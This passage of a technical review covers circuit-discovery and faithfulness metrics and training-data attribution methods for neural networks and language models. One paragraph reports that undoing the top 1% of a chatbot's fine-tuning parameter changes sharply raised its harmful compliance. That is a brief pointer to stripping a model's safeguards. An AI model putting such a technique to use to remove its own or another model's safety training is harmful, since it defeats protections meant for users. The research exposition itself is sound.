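| Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

EAP and EAP-IG are versions of the two gradient methods that Dhawan compared, while UGS learns which edges it can ablate together. EAP-IG did best overall, and on Qwen-2.5 it easily beat the measured effects that it approximates. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. The measurements are slow, so they used fewer examples, and the effects of single edges may be a poor guide to ablating many at once. The second reason is the familiar problem with adding up single ablations, but it can't fully explain the result, since UGS evaluates many edges together and wasn't the best method either.

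As in Dhawan's fly model, the scores also had to be computed for the same ablation used in the test. On GPT-2 small, EAP scores computed for mean ablation had a CMD of 0.29, compared with 0.03 for scores computed for the test's ablation.

### Matryoshka attribution

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, reported a method that had taken first place on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one score $s_i$ per component or edge. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$ and finds the constant $c_k$ for which the mask weights

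$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$$

add up to $k$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. Each part's value becomes a mixture, with a share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and $1-\alpha_i$ of its value on the altered prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to favour the right answer. Because the order of the scores doesn't depend on $k$, each small circuit sits inside the larger ones, like a Russian doll.

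The leaderboard score is a CPR, and a ranking whose circuits all matched the model would get 1. An average of 5.6 therefore means massive overshooting. The area between the curve and 1 is never smaller than the difference between the two areas, so

$$\mathrm{CMD}\ \ge\ |\mathrm{CPR}-1|.$$

The same winning circuits must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, about six times worse than a random ranking. Their outputs favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model's do, so they don't reproduce the model's behavior.

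Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for letting large overshoots at some circuit sizes offset failures at others, and for giving small circuits too little weight. They propose compactness, the share of prompts on which a circuit still ranks the original answer above the altered one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On the validation tasks, their edge-level method had a higher average CPR than EAP-IG (6.59 versus 1.56) but lower compactness (about 0.83 versus 0.93). Sampling small budgets more often raised their method's compactness to 0.92 and lowered its CPR to 6.29.

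The training target matters just as much. On ten tasks with whole components instead of edges, training for the right answer gave an average CPR of 1.67, and training to minimise CMD gave 0.96. The second result looks poor on a leaderboard sorted by CPR, but a ranking that matched the model would also score about 0.96.

The ranking also depends on whether the researcher ablates the low-ranked or the top-ranked components. Arora and colleagues trained one version by ablating the low-ranked components and rewarding the original answer, and another by ablating the top-ranked ones and rewarding the altered answer. Each version did better on the test that matched its training. "Most important" could therefore mean the components that suffice to keep an answer or the different set that suffices to overturn it.

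The method has found causes that matter outside the benchmark. Arora and colleagues adapted it to rank the parameter changes that turned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B into a chatbot. Undoing the top 1% of those changes raised a score for harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. This is better evidence than the leaderboard because they measured both the intended effect and side effects.

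### Six choices behind every score

Even when the formula is the same, the result depends on how the experimenter carries out the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, single neurons |
| Type of part | A component's whole output, one connection, or a whole path from input to output |
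| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise, the value on another prompt |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on the altered one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way. The original study of the name-task circuit reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's output, a figure calculated by dividing $m(C)$ by $m(N)$ without subtracting $m(\varnothing)$. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave a substantially higher figure. Taking replacement values from single prompts instead of averages gave a lower one, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations of choices gave results above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis,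 which specified connections at particular positions, had a median well over 100%.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether the outputs are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's outputs on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 89%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 138%. Miller and colleagues also got much higher figures on the real circuit by averaging the ratios. They found that large errors on single prompts can occur despite an average near 100%. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

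Miller and colleagues give a case where the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, so the variation described above can't all be measurement error around a true value. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the letters so far are x. One of the transformer's connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the ablation instead replaces the connection's value with its value from another input, nothing changes and the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and three discovery methods that use replacement had failed to recover it fully. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit that matched their own ablation. In the name task, the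 choice of ablation also decides whether the circuit has to include the components that make the model produce a name at all.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A faithfulness score could depend on all these choices and still rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would naturally preserve more of the model's behavior.

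They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness, $F$, measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts (technically, the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Behaviour, $Q$, was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's, mistakes included. For one task, comparing years, they counted valid answers instead. They always measured $Q$ with replacement values from other prompts (resampling), whereas for $F$ they tried resampling, means and zeros. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ if

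$$Q(B)>Q(W)\quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues began with 14 tasks that each had a reference circuit. Four used pretrained language models with published circuits, and ten used small models built to contain a known mechanism. They made rival circuits by swapping some of the reference circuit's parts for parts outside it. They used no discovery method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs of rivals in the four language-model tasks. With zeros, it misranked 53% of the pairs in the year task, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 26 percentage points less accurate.

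They then ran four discovery methods, 30 times each per task, and compared the circuits each method returned. The table gives the share of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in $Q$ when choosing by faithfulness gave the wrong circuit. ACDC removes connections one by one if doing so barely changes the output, and Edge-SP learns a mask.

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
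|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Some of the reversals in the resampling column are probably chance, so its percentages overstate the problem. $Q$ comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each, so in a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. A fair comparison would be how often the ranking of the same circuits by $Q$ changes from one set of prompts to another.

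Other misrankings may come from the difference between probabilities and answers. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 51% on one prompt, and a circuit gives it 49%. The circuit's answer is wrong, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the model gives the right answer 99% on another prompt and a circuit gives it 60%, the answer is unchanged but the divergence is 0.46. A researcher who cares about probabilities could reasonably prefer the first circuit. Using a different formula didn't remove the problem, though. Two other measures of faithfulness misranked 16% and 18% of the pairs, similar to the original measure.

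The larger losses mostly occur with zero ablation, where $Q$ isn't a neutral measure because it always uses resampling. A circuit's behaviour is defined only once the experimenter chooses what replaces the rest of the network. So the zero column mainly shows that success under one ablation is a poor predictor of success under another. That matters to anyone who relies on zero ablation, but it doesn't show which circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

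Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the abnormal inputs that ablation feeds to the remaining parts, which may disrupt one circuit less than another. They took 100 misranked pairs whose reversal had held up on new prompts and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 pairs, on new prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible connections was enough.

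The search covered up to 50 restorations per pair, so each two-way comparison had many chances to flip. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Restored signals may also carry information that the circuit can't compute, as happened in Dhawan's fly model. Still, the experiment shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals outside both.

### Specific, consistent, unique?

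The phrase "the circuit for addition" implies that the circuit is specific to addition, that it is much the same for every sum, and that there is only one. Faithfulness doesn't measure any of these properties. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested the first two in five language models on six tasks. It defined an example's circuit as the top 10% of parts, and a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. It did this once with attention heads and feed-forward layers as the parts, and once with single neurons. The figures are for circuits found with EAP-IG.

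| | Heads and layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that lies in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, since ablating one task's circuit damages a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. In one of the models, circuits of learned features resembled the neuron circuits in both respects.

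The task circuits overlap heavily, which explains the first column. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them feed-forward layers that probably do general work for any task. Such parts can be necessary for addition, and a forecast that leaves them out will fail, but they don't explain what is special about addition. The choice of method also changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

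*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested uniqueness by trying every subset of small groups of neurons. The questions took two steps to answer. One asked for the villain in the story of the Lion King's main character, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model prefer Simba. Across three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this kind of replacement made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

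Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure them all. A few neurons were often enough to tip the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets that shared no neurons could each tip it, so neither was the only cause. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the data. The study is small, and Yavuz looked for alternatives only within the 12 selected neurons, so there may be others it missed. Yavuz also cites earlier work that found several faithful circuits for the same task, both in small networks, where the researchers could list every candidate, and in large language models.

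A second experiment suggests that comparison with random neurons is not a sufficient control. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions. But replacing the same neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The values were nearly the same on every question, so the neurons apparently supplied a constant that the model needs and no information about any particular capital.

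### Does faithfulness at least expose missing parts?

A defender of faithfulness can accept all this and reply that the test was only meant to eliminate candidates. A circuit that lacks a necessary part will fail, and ruling out bad circuits is useful even if several good ones pass.

The evidence supports the reply for large omissions under resampling. The swaps made by Geng and colleagues test it directly, because each removes parts of a circuit that worked. The table gives the average $Q$, a form of faithfulness that measures how well the circuit performs with everything else resampled.

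| Share of the circuit replaced | Name task (963 connections) | Comparing years (235 connections) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| One connection | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 53.0% | 55.7% |

Removing a single connection barely changes the faithfulness score, although removing a fifth of the circuit clearly does. Either most single connections aren't necessary, or the test is too coarse to show that they are.

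Zero ablation can give an incomplete circuit a better faithfulness score than a complete one. In one of the small models with a known mechanism, the complete mechanism reproduced 99.9% of the answers under resampling. Geng and colleagues compared it with circuits from which they had removed parts. Zero ablation gave the incomplete circuit the better score in 72% of comparisons, although these higher-scoring circuits reproduced 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. A poor score can therefore mean that the ablation disrupted a complete circuit.

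A perfect score doesn't guarantee completeness either, whichever ablation is used. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the output, a part P outside it adds 2, another outside part R subtracts 2, and the output with everything ablated is 0. The full model outputs 3, and it still outputs 3 when P and R are ablated together, so the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1. But ablating P alone lowers the output to 1, so P is necessary by any ordinary standard. Parts that oppose each other are common in real models, as the counterweights of Ahmad and colleagues show. Errors can also cancel across prompts, when a circuit overshoots on some and falls short on others.

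Testing more than one ablation would catch such cases. If nothing outside the circuit matters, ablating any random selection of outside parts should leave the output unchanged, and ablating a selection that included P but not R would refute the claim. The experimenter can also ablate the circuit itself and compare the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size and makeup. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating circuits of heads and layers clearly did more damage than ablating the random sets on five of the six tasks. The exception was Boolean logic, where the same parts recurred from example to example but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random ones.

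## Testing claims about training steps and the order of data

Claims about training are harder to test than claims about circuits. An experimenter can test a circuit by changing the finished model, but training is over by the time anyone examines the model. Suppose someone claims that the fox classifier learned its mistake from one photograph at step 500. To check this, the experimenter needs the model as it was at that step, the exact batches that followed, and enough compute to repeat training from there without the photograph.

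### Removing one use of an example

Write $\theta_T$ for the final parameters of a run, and $\theta'_T$ for those of a replay that omits example $z$ from the batch at step $s$. In symbols, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out for a test example $q$ is:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z;q)=\ell(\theta'_T,q)-\ell(\theta_T,q)$$

A positive value means that this use of $z$ lowered the final loss. Hara and colleagues introduced the quantity in 2019 as "SGD-influence", and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gave it the name used here.

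Everything else in the run stays as recorded, including any other uses of the same example. The one-parameter model from earlier shows why this matters. The parameter starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to a target, which is 1 for example A and 3 for example B. This time the run uses A, then B, then A again.

| Uses of A left out | Parameter after each step | Change in final output |
|---|---|---|
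| None | 0.5, 1.75, 1.375 | |
| The first | 0, 1.5, 1.25 | −0.125 |
| The second | 0.5, 1.75, 1.75 | +0.375 |
| Both | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | +0.125 |

The two uses of A have opposite effects, so a single score for A can't describe both. Their separate effects sum to +0.25, but removing both uses changes the output by only +0.125. This is because the last step halves any difference that already exists, so the first use has half as much effect when the second follows it.

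Wang and colleagues point out that a classical influence function depends only on the final model, so it gives identical copies of an example the same score wherever they occurred in training. Large language models are often trained on each example only once. Omitting one use is then the same as omitting the example, but the effect still depends on when the example was used.

### How a change travels to the end of training

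Under plain gradient descent, leaving $z$ out of step $s$ shifts the next parameters by $\eta_s\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$, where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, the number that sets how far each step moves. The altered model then sees the same batches as the original, but its gradients are slightly different because its parameters are. To first order, step $t$ multiplies the difference between the two models by $I-\eta_tH_t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Multiplying all the later factors together gives an estimate:

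$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z;q)\approx\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,q)^{\top}\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

In the one-parameter model every factor is 0.5. Leaving out the first A shifts the parameter by −0.5, and the next two steps each halve that shift, leaving −0.125, as in the table. The formula is exact in this model because the curvature of the loss is constant, but it is an approximation in a neural network, where the curvature changes.

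MAGIC works through such a chain separately for each test example. Wang and colleagues instead collect everything that doesn't involve the test example into what they call a data value embedding:

$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z)=\eta_s\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)$$

This is an estimate of how the final parameters would differ without that use of $z$. Once the estimate is saved, the score for any test example is the dot product of the estimate and that example's gradient, even if the example was chosen after training.

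To compute the embeddings, they replace each Hessian with a sum of products of gradients. The embedding then takes a form that is easier to interpret:

$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z)=\eta_s\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)-\eta_s\sum_{t>s}\sum_{z'\in B_t}\big(\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')^{\top}\nabla\ell(\theta_s,z)\big)\,\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(t)}(z')$$

Each later example $z'$ with a similar gradient reduces the influence of $z$. For instance, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it, since the model would have learned the same things from them.

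Wang and colleagues checked the scores by replaying the training of a small network on handwritten digits. They removed single images from the last of three passes through the data or from all three. The embeddings' scores had a high rank correlation with the measured effects in both cases. The influence function's scores had a very weak correlation with them and were necessarily the same for both kinds of removal.

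They then applied the method to the language model Pythia-410M, which they trained on 1% of a large text collection. Their scores put the batches with the most influence on the final model in a very short period at the start of training. Influence then stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end. They tested a practical consequence of this pattern rather than checking it directly with replays. Picking batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave almost the same performance as doing so throughout. This is decent evidence about when data selection helps, but it barely tests the scores of individual examples, because the selection rule compared gradients and didn't use the embeddings.

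### Correcting for the optimizer

The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers train most language models with AdamW. This optimizer keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and another, $v$, of the squared gradient. Apart from a slight shrinking of the parameters, its update is roughly

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

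where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Leaving a photograph out at step 500 therefore changes both running averages as well as the parameters, and the averages go on affecting later steps. The division matters too, since it lets a parameter with small gradients move about as far as one with large gradients.

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues separated three sources of error in this kind of attribution. The formula may describe a different training procedure from the one the developers used ("config-level" error). It may describe the right procedure but only to first order ("algorithm-level"). Rounding and other hardware effects can also make two otherwise identical runs differ ("system-level"), which limits the accuracy of the replay too. They found that the hardware effects were relatively small and that the main mismatch in procedure was the wrong optimizer.

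Their correction, AdamW-influence, carries forward the changes to the parameters, to $m$ and to $v$ together. This triples the memory and computation of the main calculation. To test it, they replayed each training run with one example left out, and repeated this for 50 examples per language model and 200 per image classifier. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

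| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
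| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

These effects of single examples can be measured only because every random choice is fixed. But the runs were very short, at most 96 steps for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. Llama's learning rate was scheduled to rise gradually over the first 100 steps, so the run ended before reaching the rate in the table.

The correlations fall as the learning rate rises, and Deng and colleagues traced this to the first-order approximation. Each later training step adds a small error, which is larger when the step is larger, and the errors accumulate. On the digits, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training at all three learning rates tested, but less well for earlier batches. The very end of training is the easy case because a change made at the last step has no later steps to pass through.

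They also derived an estimate of this error that requires no replay. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the final parameters of both digit networks. If it works as well on larger models, researchers could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

The same trade-off appeared when the scores were used to choose training data during the run. Looking more steps ahead captures more of an example's eventual effect but adds more error. The best horizon on the digits was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

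### From a hundred steps to a whole run

A pretraining run lasts many thousands of steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues tried to attribute an entire run, using language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training text came from the web and half was arithmetic in four formats. The arithmetic included combinations such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The test consisted of 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

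For the 86M model, the derivative that MAGIC passes backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, well above the limit of about $10^{38}$ in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Almost 45% of the text blocks had no finite score. Capping the derivative on the backward pass made all the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, both indistinguishable from chance. Each check used only 12 retrained models, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

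Scores were much higher over short stretches. The four 100-step stretches described earlier began at checkpoints where the 152M model solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems, and the median LDS was at least 0.99 in all but the second. On the 86M model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Smaller batches also lowered the scores, and the experiment didn't fully separate the effect of batch size from that of stretch length.

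So the usable horizon here is a tiny part of a run. The scores also explain the smooth fall in loss but not the jump in the number of problems solved. That number changed by only a few within any window.

The pattern across the four arithmetic formats carried over to other seeds, although the rankings of single blocks did not. Lee and colleagues measured how often each family of blocks appeared among the 5% most helpful and the 5% most harmful, relative to its share of the text. They then deleted one family at a time and continued training from the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems. The last column shows the average over three seeds.

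| Family | Among most helpful | Among most harmful | Problems solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 times its share | 2.43 times | 0 |
| Separate facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | | | 148 |

The more often an arithmetic family appeared among the most helpful blocks, the more its deletion hurt. With four families, a perfect match in order would happen by chance one time in 24. The scores still didn't predict the size of the effect. Worked examples were almost as common among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful, and each family's average score was close to zero, so adding up the scores would predict that deleting worked examples makes little difference. Without them, the model learned nothing that the test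 could detect. The deletion removed a whole family over eight passes through the data, which is far beyond the small changes for which the scores are accurate.

Another, more mundane explanation for that zero is that deleting the worked examples may have removed the answer format along with the arithmetic. Worked examples were the only family in the format of the test, and some of these models answered up to 99% of problems in notation close to their training data but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English.

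Lee and colleagues trained one 86M-parameter model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model trained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the other solved 26. Attribution within the arithmetic phase was very accurate for both models, with an LDS above 0.99, but it covered only that short window, so it could assign nothing to the earlier training that had made the difference.

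### Simulating a run in any order

Leaving an example out is the wrong intervention for a claim about order, such as "the classifier should have seen clear photographs before blurred ones". There the examples stay the same and only their places change. Guu and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with Simfluence. Given any sequence of training examples, their simulator predicts the loss on a test example after every step:

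$$L_t=a(c_t)\,L_{t-1}+b(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Every training example has a multiplier and an amount to add, and $a(c_t)$ is the sum of the multipliers over the batch, while $b(c_t)$ is the sum of the amounts. Guu and colleagues fitted the multipliers and amounts to losses recorded in earlier runs, with a separate regression for each test example.

Suppose two training examples each halve the loss, which starts at 100. The first one used lowers it to 50 and the second lowers it to 25, so the first gets credit for a drop of 50 and the second for a drop of 25, although the examples are equally useful. Leaving out either one raises the final loss by 25, but leaving out both raises it by 75, so a purely additive model can't reproduce all of these results.

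In that example the final loss is 25 in either order. Order changes the outcome when one example multiplies the loss and another adds to it or subtracts from it. If one halves the loss and the other subtracts 10, halving first takes the loss from 100 to 50 to 40, while subtracting first takes it from 100 to 90 to 45. However, the simulator predicts the same future for any two histories that lead to the same loss, even if the models behind them are very different.

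Guu and colleagues compared it with TracIn, a method from 2020. In its ideal form, TracIn credits an example with the drops in test loss at the steps that used it. The usual form, TracIn-CP, estimates those drops from a few saved checkpoints:

$$\sum_{t\in\text{checkpoints}}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)^{\top}\nabla\ell(\theta_t,q)$$

Both versions add a fixed amount for each example, so they are special cases of the simulator with $a=1$. Guu and colleagues tested the simulators on two tasks, COPA and RTE. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and in RTE it decides whether one statement follows from another. For each task, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model 32 times, updating only a small part of it. They used 20 runs to fit the simulators, 2 to adjust them and 10 to test them. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and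 actual final losses.

| Predictor | COPA | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn-CP, 10 checkpoints | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Added amounts only, from measured losses | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Multipliers only | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On COPA, most of the improvement over TracIn-CP came from fitting measured losses instead of estimating them from gradients. On RTE, combining multipliers with added amounts mattered more. When all the model's parameters were trained, the full simulator's correlations were lower, between 0.38 and 0.81 depending on the model and task.

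These figures aren't comparable with an LDS, which compares different training sets for the same test example. The correlation here compares different test examples within each run, so a predictor scores higher if it captures which ones are always hard. The held-out runs also changed both the order of the data and the selection of 64 examples from a pool of 100, so they don't show how well the simulator predicts the effect of order alone.

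A successor, *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (2024), computes the simulator's inputs from the text of each example. The simulator can therefore simulate training on examples that no earlier run included, and can predict both loss and measures of text quality.

### Tests that change only the order

A curriculum is a planned order of training data, classically from easy to hard. Testing whether the order itself helps requires holding the data fixed, as *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) did when comparing easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random orders for mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separated the effect of order from the effect of selection by taking the examples that a language model had seen before its best checkpoint under a curriculum, shuffling them and training again. Training on the shuffled examples worked better than training on a random draw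 from the full collection, so leaving out the hardest texts helped. Training on the same examples in the planned order worked better still, so the order helped too.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reversed one of its curricula for a model with 31 million parameters. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower for most of training, and the curriculum's late advantage disappeared. These experiments show that order can matter, but none of them tested a prediction of how much.

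Experiments that change the order of the data also leave open why the order matters, because moving a text to a later step usually changes the learning rate at which the model sees it. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says such experiments also rarely separate the effect of data order from that of the optimizer's stored averages, which still contain traces of earlier batches. It suggests swapping the curriculum while freezing the optimizer's state, and swapping the optimizer's state while keeping the curriculum fixed.

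The closest thing to a prediction test for order comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*. They train once in a reference order and record the parameters $\theta_t$ at every step. They also compute the update that each batch would have caused at each of those points, and how that update varies with the parameters. For a new order, with batch $B$ at step $t$, they estimate the new parameters $\gamma_t$ one step at a time:

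$$\gamma_{t+1}\approx\gamma_t-\eta\Big[\Gamma(\theta_t,B)+\nabla\Gamma(\theta_t,B)\,(\gamma_t-\theta_t)\Big]$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the optimizer's update before scaling by the learning rate. In the one-parameter model, with A then B as the reference order, the method predicts the result of B then A exactly. B moves the parameter from 0 to 1.5. A's gradient at the reference point of 0.5 is −0.5, and the method adds the gap of 1 between 1.5 and 0.5 to get a gradient of 0.5. The final step then lowers the parameter by 0.25, to 1.25.

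They tested this on a language model with 636 million parameters and Wikipedia text divided into between 8 and 256 batches. In each of six settings, they retrained the model in ten random orders and compared the predicted and measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their baseline was a random guess between the lowest and highest of the ten results. The formula above had an error 20% to 56% smaller than the baseline's, and a second-order version had an error 22% to 59% smaller. The baseline is weak because always guessing the middle of the range would reduce the error by about 25% if the results were evenly spread, so in some settings the method did no better than this constant guess. A rank correlation over more orders would be much more informative.

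The second experiment is more convincing. A search program used the predictions to look for good orders, and the researchers then trained the model in the orders it found. With 256 batches, the order chosen using the second-order version gave a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for a random order and 1.365 for the best of three difficulty-based curricula. With 8 batches, the second-order version gained almost nothing over the best curriculum. The predictions were more useful for choosing an order than for estimating its perplexity. For the chosen 256-batch order, the predicted perplexity was 1.346, an error about half as large as the gain over a random order. Perplexities this close to 1 are unusual for ordinary English text, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other setups.

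Yang and colleagues also used a batch's position in the training order to predict how well the model would remember it. Retraining with 8 batches confirmed the main pattern, that the model remembers later batches better.

### When the learner collects its own data

All the replays so far keep the later data as recorded. That stops being the obvious choice when the model affects what it trains on next. Suppose the fox classifier chooses which new photographs people should label, and asks for more of any animal it is unsure about. At step 500 it trains on a mislabelled fox, becomes unsure about foxes and requests 40 more of them. (The figures are invented, and a higher margin is better.)

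| | Later photographs | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Include 40 extra foxes | 1.0 |
| Mislabelled fox omitted, later data held fixed | Include 40 extra foxes | 1.2 |
| Mislabelled fox omitted, classifier chooses again | No extra foxes | 0.3 |

If the later data is held fixed, the mislabelled photograph did harm. If the classifier can choose its later data again, the photograph helped, because the confusion it caused led the classifier to choose useful data. Both answers are correct, since the first is about what the classifier learned from the photograph, while the second is about what would have happened without it.

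*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, from April 2026, calls the first question replay and the second conditional intervention, and gives the relation between them. For a small change in the weight of one event,

$$\text{effect with new data}=\text{average replay effect}+\sum_c\dot Q(c)\,F(c).$$

Each $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $F(c)$ is the final result after that sequence, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the event's weight. In ordinary training the model doesn't affect the later data, so every $\dot Q(c)$ is zero and only the replay effect remains. The paper proves that the two answers can have opposite signs even for a learner that makes just two choices between two options.

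A researcher could know the result of replaying every possible future, and how likely each one originally was, and still not know how those likelihoods would shift if the learner were changed. The paper proves this with pairs of environments that have identical replay information but differ in the effect with new data.

There is an exception when the learner affects later data only through its own actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known. One can then reweight recorded futures. If the original learner took a recorded action with probability 0.5, and the changed learner would take it with probability 0.6, that action multiplies the future's weight by 1.2. This works only if the original learner had some chance of taking every action the changed one might take. If the original fox classifier was certain to request the extra foxes, every recorded future includes that request,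 and reweighting can't estimate what would happen without them.

The two answers also converge as the learning rate shrinks. The gap between them is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, provided that no action becomes almost certain or almost impossible.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the correction can be small in practice. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, records the results and trains on them before acting again. Their estimate carries a change forward with the same kind of per-step factor as before, and adds a second term for the change in the data that the altered model would collect. They tested it on two simulated robots over two consecutive rounds of training, and let the retrained models collect new data. The LDS was 0.19 on one robot and 0.22 on the other, with or without the second term,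 compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

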